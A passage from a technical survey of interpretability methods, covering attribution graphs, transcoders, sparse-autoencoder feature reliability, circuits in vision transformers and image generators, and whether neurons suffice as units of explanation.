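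Pruning removes nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes and lower the explained part of the behavior by about 20%. The measure of influence ignores signs, so a node that strongly supports an answer through one path and opposes it through another still counts as influential.

Training the transcoders takes most of the compute. Once they are trained, computing the edges of a graph with at most 7,500 features takes a few seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that builds these graphs for popular open-weight models.

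### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so they grouped features with similar meanings and roles by hand. In the simplified graph, the token "Dallas" activates a group of Dallas features, which activates a group of Texas features. The word "capital" activates a second chain, which leads to features for naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features both promote a group that makes the model write "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to "Austin" that skips Texas, so the model appears to use both strategies described at the start of this section.

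The graph describes the copy of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on the original by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal level. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model output something other than a capital.

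They also ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce the capital of a state that the prompt never mentions. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required activating the replacement features more strongly.

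Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published come from these successes. The graphs may also be useful without anyone reading them. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports that when models answer from retrieved documents, correct answers tend to have deeper and better connected graphs than unfaithful ones. It uses this difference to train a classifier that detects unfaithful answers from the graph's structure alone.

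### Where the copy and the model diverge

More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first feature. They also made the same changes in the copy and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged more with every further layer, and their sizes diverged much faster than their directions. Graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains.

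Cross-layer transcoders reduce the problem by shortening the chains. The average path from token to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders that each write to one layer. The shorter paths can also hide what the model does. For a prompt about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version put the Copenhagen features in the first layer and did not show them strengthening each other.

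Other gaps arise because the method holds attention patterns fixed and its features don't fully reconstruct the model's activations. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "(B)" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph correctly traces the answer to the "B" in the list of options, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that option, which is how the model chose it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds an explanation of attention patterns in terms of pairs of interacting features. In another case, the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent what the features fail to reconstruct, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

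### Circuits in a vision transformer

An image has hundreds of patches, and a graph with a node for every feature at every patch would be far too large to read. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), made the graph smaller in two ways. They averaged each feature over all patches, and they connected SAE features in the residual stream of neighboring layers directly, without separate nodes for attention and MLPs. The importance of a connection from feature $u$ to feature $d$ is

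$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

where $m$ is the model's score for the predicted class and $u'$ is the feature's median level. Starting from the last layer, the method keeps the few most important features, then the features in the layer before that contribute most to those, and so on back to the first layer.

For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, features for the color green dominate the first six layers. Features for round shapes follow, then features for round fruit, and finally a feature that is active only for Granny Smiths. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the feature circuits explained 94% of the class score in a standard vision transformer, compared with 61% for circuits of neurons. Without a correction for the noisy gradients of vision transformers, the feature circuits explained 74%.

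Kim and colleagues used the circuits to find spurious correlations, which are cues that often accompany a class without belonging to it. Many freight cars in the training photographs have graffiti, and in the circuit for one freight car, the class feature depended on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. For each of seven classes, they identified a spurious feature in one image and ablated it. They tested how well the model separates real members of a class from images that contain only the spurious cue. The average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. A method that examines all the training images of each class reached an AUROC of 0.917.

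Because of these simplifications, the graph doesn't show where in the image a feature acted or how the attention layers and MLPs turned "green" and "round" into "apple".

### When the set of active features changes

Standard attribution graphs contain only the features active on the prompt, but an output can also depend on a feature being suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar names that suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer about an unfamiliar name, a graph would have to include the features that should have been active and made it decline.

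A related problem appears when researchers use a graph to predict the effect of an intervention. The graph contains slopes from the original run and predicts changes only in features that were active then. But in a TopK SAE, a small change in the scores can replace one active feature with another. Li examined this in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*.

Suppose a TopK SAE with $k=1$ has two features with scores of 5.0 and 4.8. An intervention at an earlier layer lowers the first score by 0.3 and does not change the second.

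| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Coefficient before | 5.0 | 0 |
| Score after | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Coefficient after, as the graph predicts | 4.7 | 0 |
| Coefficient after, in fact | 0 | 4.8 |

The graph predicts the scores perfectly but gets both coefficients wrong. Li measures the error as the length of the mistake divided by the length of the true change, so a perfect prediction has an error of 0 and a prediction of no change has an error of 1. The error here is 0.97. A feature's margin is how far its score must move before the feature enters or leaves the active set. The first feature's score fell by 0.3, which is more than its margin of 0.2.

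In five public pairs of TopK SAEs on neighboring layers of small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed the set of active features at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Features that entered or left this set made up most of the total change. Reducing a feature by only a tenth changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases.

Li's correction, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, including the inactive ones, and then applies the TopK rule again. This gives the right answer in the toy case. When one feature was zeroed in the Pythia-70M SAEs at layers 3 and 4, the margin graph lowered the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. With a ReLU SAE, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075, because a ReLU coefficient rises gradually from zero instead of jumping. JumpReLU, the rule in Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders, also allows jumps, but Li didn't measure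 it.

Better predictions of the coefficients didn't give better predictions of the output. Li wrote both sets of predicted coefficients into Pythia-70M and compared the resulting preference between two verb forms with the true effect of the intervention. The average error was 0.146 with the original active set and 0.285 with the new one. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237.

The toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions and the activation vector is $(5.0,4.8)$. The SAE reconstructs $(5.0,0)$, leaving an error of $(0,4.8)$. The intervention changes the vector to $(4.7,4.8)$. Li's test inserts the new coefficients but keeps the old error. With the original active set, the sum is $(4.7,0)+(0,4.8)=(4.7,4.8)$, which equals the actual vector. With the new set, it is $(0,4.8)+(0,4.8)=(0,9.6)$, because the second feature is counted twice. In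 the real model, the reconstruction error changes with the active set and cancels most of the jump.

Much of the switching therefore comes from the SAE's cutoff rather than from a large change in the model. Selecting again helps researchers who want to know which features an intervention will turn on or off, but it isn't a general improvement to attribution graphs. Even for that purpose, rerunning the model is often better. On a data-center graphics processor, rerunning the model took 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions, while the margin graph took 10.3. When Li removed all 16 active features of the Pythia-70M SAE at once, the margin graph was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one.

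### From prompt words and noise to a visual feature

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, built attribution graphs for the image generator FLUX. FLUX's first 19 blocks process text tokens and image patches in separate streams that exchange information only through shared attention. The next 38 blocks process text and image together. The researchers trained one transcoder for each stream in the first 16 blocks. Each transcoder adjusts its input according to the denoising step, as TIDE does.

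The method starts each graph from one visual feature, such as one for cat eyes, at one patch and one denoising step. It freezes attention and normalization, then traces the feature's score back to earlier features in both streams, to error nodes, and finally to the prompt's words and the noisy patches. Tracing every feature at every patch would take too long, so the method follows only the most influential ones, using at most 1,000 backward passes. This takes about 40 minutes on one H100 processor. The method then adds up each feature's contributions over all patches.

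Mazur and colleagues made such graphs for 20 visual features at each of the four steps of the fast version of FLUX. At the first step, 89.9% of the attribution came from the text stream. By the last step, this share had fallen to 5.4%, and the rest came from the image itself. To test this, they suppressed the text features for "cat" in 36 images. This removed the cat from 72% of the images when done during the first two steps, and from none when done during the last two. The slower version of FLUX showed the same shift, and the shift in Stable Diffusion 3.5 was about half as large.

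An image that starts as noise can contribute little at first, and Tinaz and colleagues had already found that layouts form early, so the overall pattern isn't new. The graphs also show which features are involved, including some that work against a concept. In the graph of a cat feature, one text feature active on the word "dog" has many negative edges. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures but produced a cat in only one. When Mazur and colleagues also reversed the feature with the negative edges, 36% of the pictures showed a cat. They changed the strength of the edit at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate that feature's effect.

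### Correcting a color prior

FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. In the graph of a visual feature for red, text features on the words "stop sign" increase the feature's activation and text features for "white" decrease it, but the "stop sign" features usually have the stronger effect. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three of the text features that support it. For each of three prompts, this gave the requested color in 26 to 30 of 30 images, while suppressing the red feature alone corrected only a minority.

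Four features might do better than one simply because there are more of them. The researchers therefore compared several ways of choosing the other three, using eight prompts with 30 images each. An annotator who didn't know which method had produced each edited picture compared it with the original and chose from a fixed list of answers.

| Features suppressed | Requested color | Still red | Object destroyed |
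|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Plus three that stand out against a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Plus three that are most often active with it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's features scored 82.1%, against 76.7% for the features most often active together with red, but the difference is not statistically significant. Their clearer advantage is that they destroyed fewer objects, roughly 33. Thirty of those were from the prompt for a blue strawberry, so the graph's features almost never damaged objects from the other seven prompts. With only eight prompts, one or two could account for much of the difference between the methods. Results from the slower FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 make this less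 likely, since the graph's features did better there on both measures, although a vision-language model was the only judge.

The edits multiplied each coefficient by −80, so they don't show whether the stop sign would turn white if the features were merely absent. The strong negative edits of Surkov and colleagues have the same limitation.

Blind labeling keeps wishful thinking out of the judgments of the pictures, but the choice of what to test can still be biased. Mazur and colleagues looked through about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find their cases. They say they kept a graph because it suggested a testable hypothesis, not because the intervention later worked. Ten of their experiments had blind labels. Five of these used three annotators, and the other five, including the color comparison, used one.

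Each graph also covers only a small part of image generation, since it explains the score of one feature at one step. When that feature is visual, other features account for just 46% of its score in the pruned graph, error nodes for 30%, and the prompt and noisy patches for 12%. Pruning removes the rest. The graph leaves out the last three separate-stream blocks and all 38 later blocks, so it does not trace what happens between the red feature and the finished stop sign.

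## Whether the concepts belong to the model or to the dictionary

SAE features can predict and change a model's outputs without being the units the model uses. The stronger claim, that the features are the model's own concepts, depends on four premises: the model stores concepts as directions in its activation vectors, only a few of these concepts are present at once, training an SAE recovers their directions, and a person can name what the SAE has recovered.

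### Directions and sparsity

Steering with a single feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, supports the idea that models store some concepts as directions. But other concepts need more than one direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at $(1,0)$, Tuesday is at about $(0.62,0.78)$. An SAE could give each day its own feature and rebuild all seven vectors, but seven separate features would not show that the days form a circle, on which moving one day ahead is always the same rotation.

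A concept can also depend on a vector's length. Suppose lengths of 1, 2 and 3 along one direction stand for three different concepts. A feature with a threshold of 1.5 is active for both longer vectors, and no threshold makes it active for only the middle one.

Training forces the SAE to use few features, so the small number of active features doesn't show that the model's concepts are sparse. A better test is how well those few features reconstruct the activation vectors. By that test, the sparsity premise holds only approximately, since GPT-4's predictions became clearly worse when reconstructions replaced its activations.

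### Different seeds, different features

If a model has one true set of features and SAEs recover it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. Their first two SAEs each had about 33,000 features and were trained on the output of the same MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order.

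An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, 30% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

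The overlap depends on how researchers build and train the SAE. It fell with larger dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap. Sharing a seed can also make SAEs look more alike. Google DeepMind used one seed for all of Gemma Scope, its public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped another team match features across layers.

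For attribution, seed dependence means that two equally accurate dictionaries can explain the same output differently. The earlier example had the vector $(3,4)$ and the gradient $(-0.3,-0.4)$, with zero as the baseline. One dictionary might represent the vector as 5 times $(0.6,0.8)$, which gives a single feature a score of 2.5. Another might represent it as 3 times $(1,0)$ plus 4 times $(0,1)$, which gives two features scores of 0.9 and 1.6. The totals are equal, and if the loss is linear, ablation will confirm all three scores. A test of faithfulness therefore can't show which dictionary contains the model's own units.

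### Splitting and absorption

Features also change with the size of the dictionary. In splitting, several narrower features replace a broad one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lowercase l. Splitting does little harm if researchers notice it, since they can add the features' scores. If they miss it, a concept divided among eleven features, as San Francisco was in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, may rank below a less important concept that has only one.

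Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" was active on most such words but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its decoder direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

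The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction $(1,0)$ and the rest of the meaning of "short" is $(0,1)$, so the word's vector is $(1,1)$. Two separate features with coefficients of 1 reconstruct it exactly, but a single feature with the direction $(0.71,0.71)$ and a coefficient of 1.41 does too. Using the single feature lowers the number of active features from 2 to 1 and the sum of the coefficients from 2 to 1.41. An SAE can therefore reduce its loss by leaving the general "starts with S" feature inactive whenever the specific "short" feature is active.

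Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four perpendicular directions, only a few of which were active at once. When the four varied independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one direction appeared only together with another, the SAE merged the two in one feature, and the feature for the other direction stayed inactive whenever both were present. So recovery can fail even when the premises about directions and sparsity are true.

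They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. An attribution score of zero for the "starts with S" feature therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use the first letter. When editing, ablating the general feature can leave the concept intact where a more specific feature has absorbed it.

### What each encoder can separate

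The rule for choosing active features also limits which concepts an SAE can find. Hindupur and colleagues show that a single ReLU or JumpReLU feature can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. TopK can isolate concepts that differ in angle, because it keeps only the k features with the largest activations.

The toy dictionary with the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ shows the difference. Suppose the vectors $(3,0)$, $(0,4)$ and $(1.5,2)$ are examples of three concepts, one for each direction. The last vector is halfway between the other two, so any linear score for it is the average of their scores. A threshold low enough to include it will therefore also include at least one of the others. But TopK with $k=1$ selects the right feature for all three vectors, because it compares the features with each other. For $(1.5,2)$, the scores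 are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, so TopK selects the third feature.

TopK has a different weakness because it uses the same number of features for every vector, although some concepts need one direction and others need several. ReLU and JumpReLU can vary the number. Hindupur and colleagues built a new SAE, SpaDE, to handle both problems. In both artificial data and real activations, it found concepts that the other designs missed. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a complete account of how models arrange concepts, so nobody can know in advance which design is right. Good reconstruction isn't enough to choose a design either, as *D-Scope* showed by comparing 150 dictionaries for image generators.

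### Whether a good label is evidence

A label can predict a feature's activity very well even if another SAE has no such feature. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting which passages would activate the feature. The closest match in the other SAE responded to single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. Features shared by more SAEs had better labels on average, but many unshared ones had good labels too.

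*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for chance, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues note that several interpretability methods, including SAEs, can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

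A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it reads. An SAE trained on those activations could therefore find a feature accurately labeled "percent signs". To show that a feature reflects something the model has learned, researchers need to run the same analysis on a random network and find a clear difference.

### Stable dictionaries and useful ones

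One way to make SAEs more consistent is to limit where their decoder directions can point. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each one to be a weighted average of real activation vectors:

$$d_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j w_{ij}=1$$

Bohacek and colleagues used this kind of constraint to compare real and generated pictures. In tests on four vision models, small changes to the data could greatly change what ordinary SAEs learned. Older dictionary-learning methods were more stable but rebuilt the activations less accurately. The archetypal constraint reduced the instability, and it works with any of the usual activation rules.

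Stability across training runs doesn't by itself show that the features belong to the model. The sparsity penalty causes absorption, so every run could absorb the same concepts in the same way.

Paulo and Belrose suggest giving up the idea of a unique set. They regard an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, which researchers could divide into categories in many ways. This is a good defense of steering, which only needs a direction to have the intended effect. It also fits attribution, if the explanation names the dictionary and doesn't claim that the features are the only possible units. It doesn't support claims that a model lacks a concept. If a new seed can produce thousands of new features, finding no deception feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. This is a problem for researchers who had hoped to use a full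 list of features to verify that a model never lies.

### Supplying the concepts

Researchers can also choose the concepts first and then look for their directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The vector for an attribute value is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences:

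$$u_{\text{next}=\text{Mary}}=\mathbb{E}[a\mid \text{next}=\text{Mary}]-\mathbb{E}[a]$$

If the averages are $(3,2)$ and $(2,2)$, the vector for "Mary" is $(1,0)$. To change the answer to another name, the edit subtracts this vector and adds the one for the new name. Adding the vectors for all three attributes to the overall average approximates the original activations, so the vectors form a small dictionary with known labels.

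Makelov and colleagues used this dictionary as a standard for judging SAEs. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences and SAEs trained on web text both contained interpretable features for the task, and some of the former allowed edits about as effective as the supervised ones. The comparison avoids the problem of uniqueness because an SAE doesn't have to find the same directions. However, researchers must already know the relevant attributes. Makelov and colleagues took theirs from an earlier study of how GPT-2 solves this task, and found the choice crucial.

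For image generators, *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds the concepts after training an SAE. For each concept, such as smiling, it trains a linear map from the SAE's coefficients to a change in the generator's activations. The training uses 1,000 real images and rewards edits that match a text description of the intended result. CASL then restricts the edit to the features with the largest weights in the map.

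He and colleagues measure selectivity by dividing the change in a classifier's score for the target attribute by the average change in its scores for other attributes. If the target score changes by 4 and the others change by 1 on average, the ratio is 4. The table compares CASL with the best of five other editing methods.

| Edit | CASL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 |
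| Big nose | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Beard | 2.16 | 2.06 |

Only the lead for smiling is large, and even there CASL's score had a spread of 2.3. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of an edit, since changes of 0.4 and 0.1 would score the same as 4 and 1. He and colleagues present the edits as a test of what the features mean, but the edits move the activations along directions the map learned, not along the SAE's decoder directions. A convincing smile therefore shows that the map can use these features to produce a smile, but not that the features produce one by themselves.

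In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) chose the concepts before training. They wrote roughly 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 from a list of concepts such as "blond hair", "on horseback" and "holding a gun". Each concept has its own block of ten numbers, which are zero in prompts without the concept and the same in every prompt with it. Training jointly fits these numbers and a decoder that turns them into the prompt's embedding. The method uses no encoder or sparsity penalty, because the list already determines which blocks are active. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics processor.

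In one test, El Harzli and colleagues replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair in a prompt about a blue-eyed girl on horseback. The training prompts had never combined blond hair and blue eyes in that setting. The researchers inspected more than 50 images from such swaps, and all of them had the right hair color. They acknowledge that hair color may be an easy case and that the swap sometimes changed other parts of the picture. The method also starts from a prompt whose concepts are already known, unless researchers add an encoder.

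Supplying the concepts makes control easier because nobody has to search thousands of features or guess their labels. In AxBench, a direction computed from labeled texts also steered better than SAE features did. But the method can find only concepts that someone thought to list. A supervised dictionary would have contained OpenAI's "provocative" feature only by luck, for example. Labels also don't guarantee that a concept is the model's own. If blond characters in the training prompts usually hold a coffee cup, the block for blond hair may include the cup.

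### Whether neurons are enough

Cammarata disputes the premise behind both learned and supervised dictionaries that a model's own neurons are the wrong units. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. In small ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific kinds. This resembles feature splitting, except that the level of detail depends on the model rather than on a dictionary size that researchers choose.

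Cammarata explains many of the remaining mixtures as the result of gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its final set of inputs looks arbitrary unless you have followed its training. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its estimate that 90% of neurons have one main job depends on the minimum activation counted and on how "one job" is defined.

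Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. By switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers, they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the important activity is sparse. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen MLPs to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which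 makes the test easier.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons with SAE features most directly. They repeated the subject-verb agreement test of Marks and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had used the numbers in an MLP's output, each of which mixes contributions from many neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also replaced integrated gradients with a form of relevance propagation, about 200 neurons explained nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and the circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features. They also found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them.

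Some researchers dispute that neurons are clean units. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A complete explanation of even one token would therefore be very long, although an explanation of one behavior may need far fewer neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still treats neurons as polysemantic because their contributions depend on context.

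Part of this disagreement is about what counts as having a single meaning. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel author makes one clear contribution on each prompt, which is enough to explain a single output. But suppressing the neuron to remove the tool from the model's answers may also damage the model's knowledge of the Gospel.

If neurons are good enough units, attribution becomes simpler. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' fixed output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, plus a possible constant. Suppose two neurons with activations of 2 and 1 have the output vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Their contributions add up to $(3,4)$, the vector that the two dictionaries described differently. With the same gradient as before, their scores are 1.4 and 1.1, again totaling 2.5. The model's weights fix this division, so it doesn't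 depend on a seed, and there is no reconstruction error. Researchers would still have to account for attention separately, and gradient scores could still fail when the output saturates.

Researchers could make edits by adding a neuron's output vector, without training a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that such vectors steer language models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. In image generators, however, SAE features did better than neurons in nearly every category of edit that Surkov and colleagues tested.

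Working with neurons also requires deciding what counts as a concept. If a fact or an object depends on many neurons, someone has to choose which ones to change together, and that grouping can be as much a product of the method as an SAE's features are.
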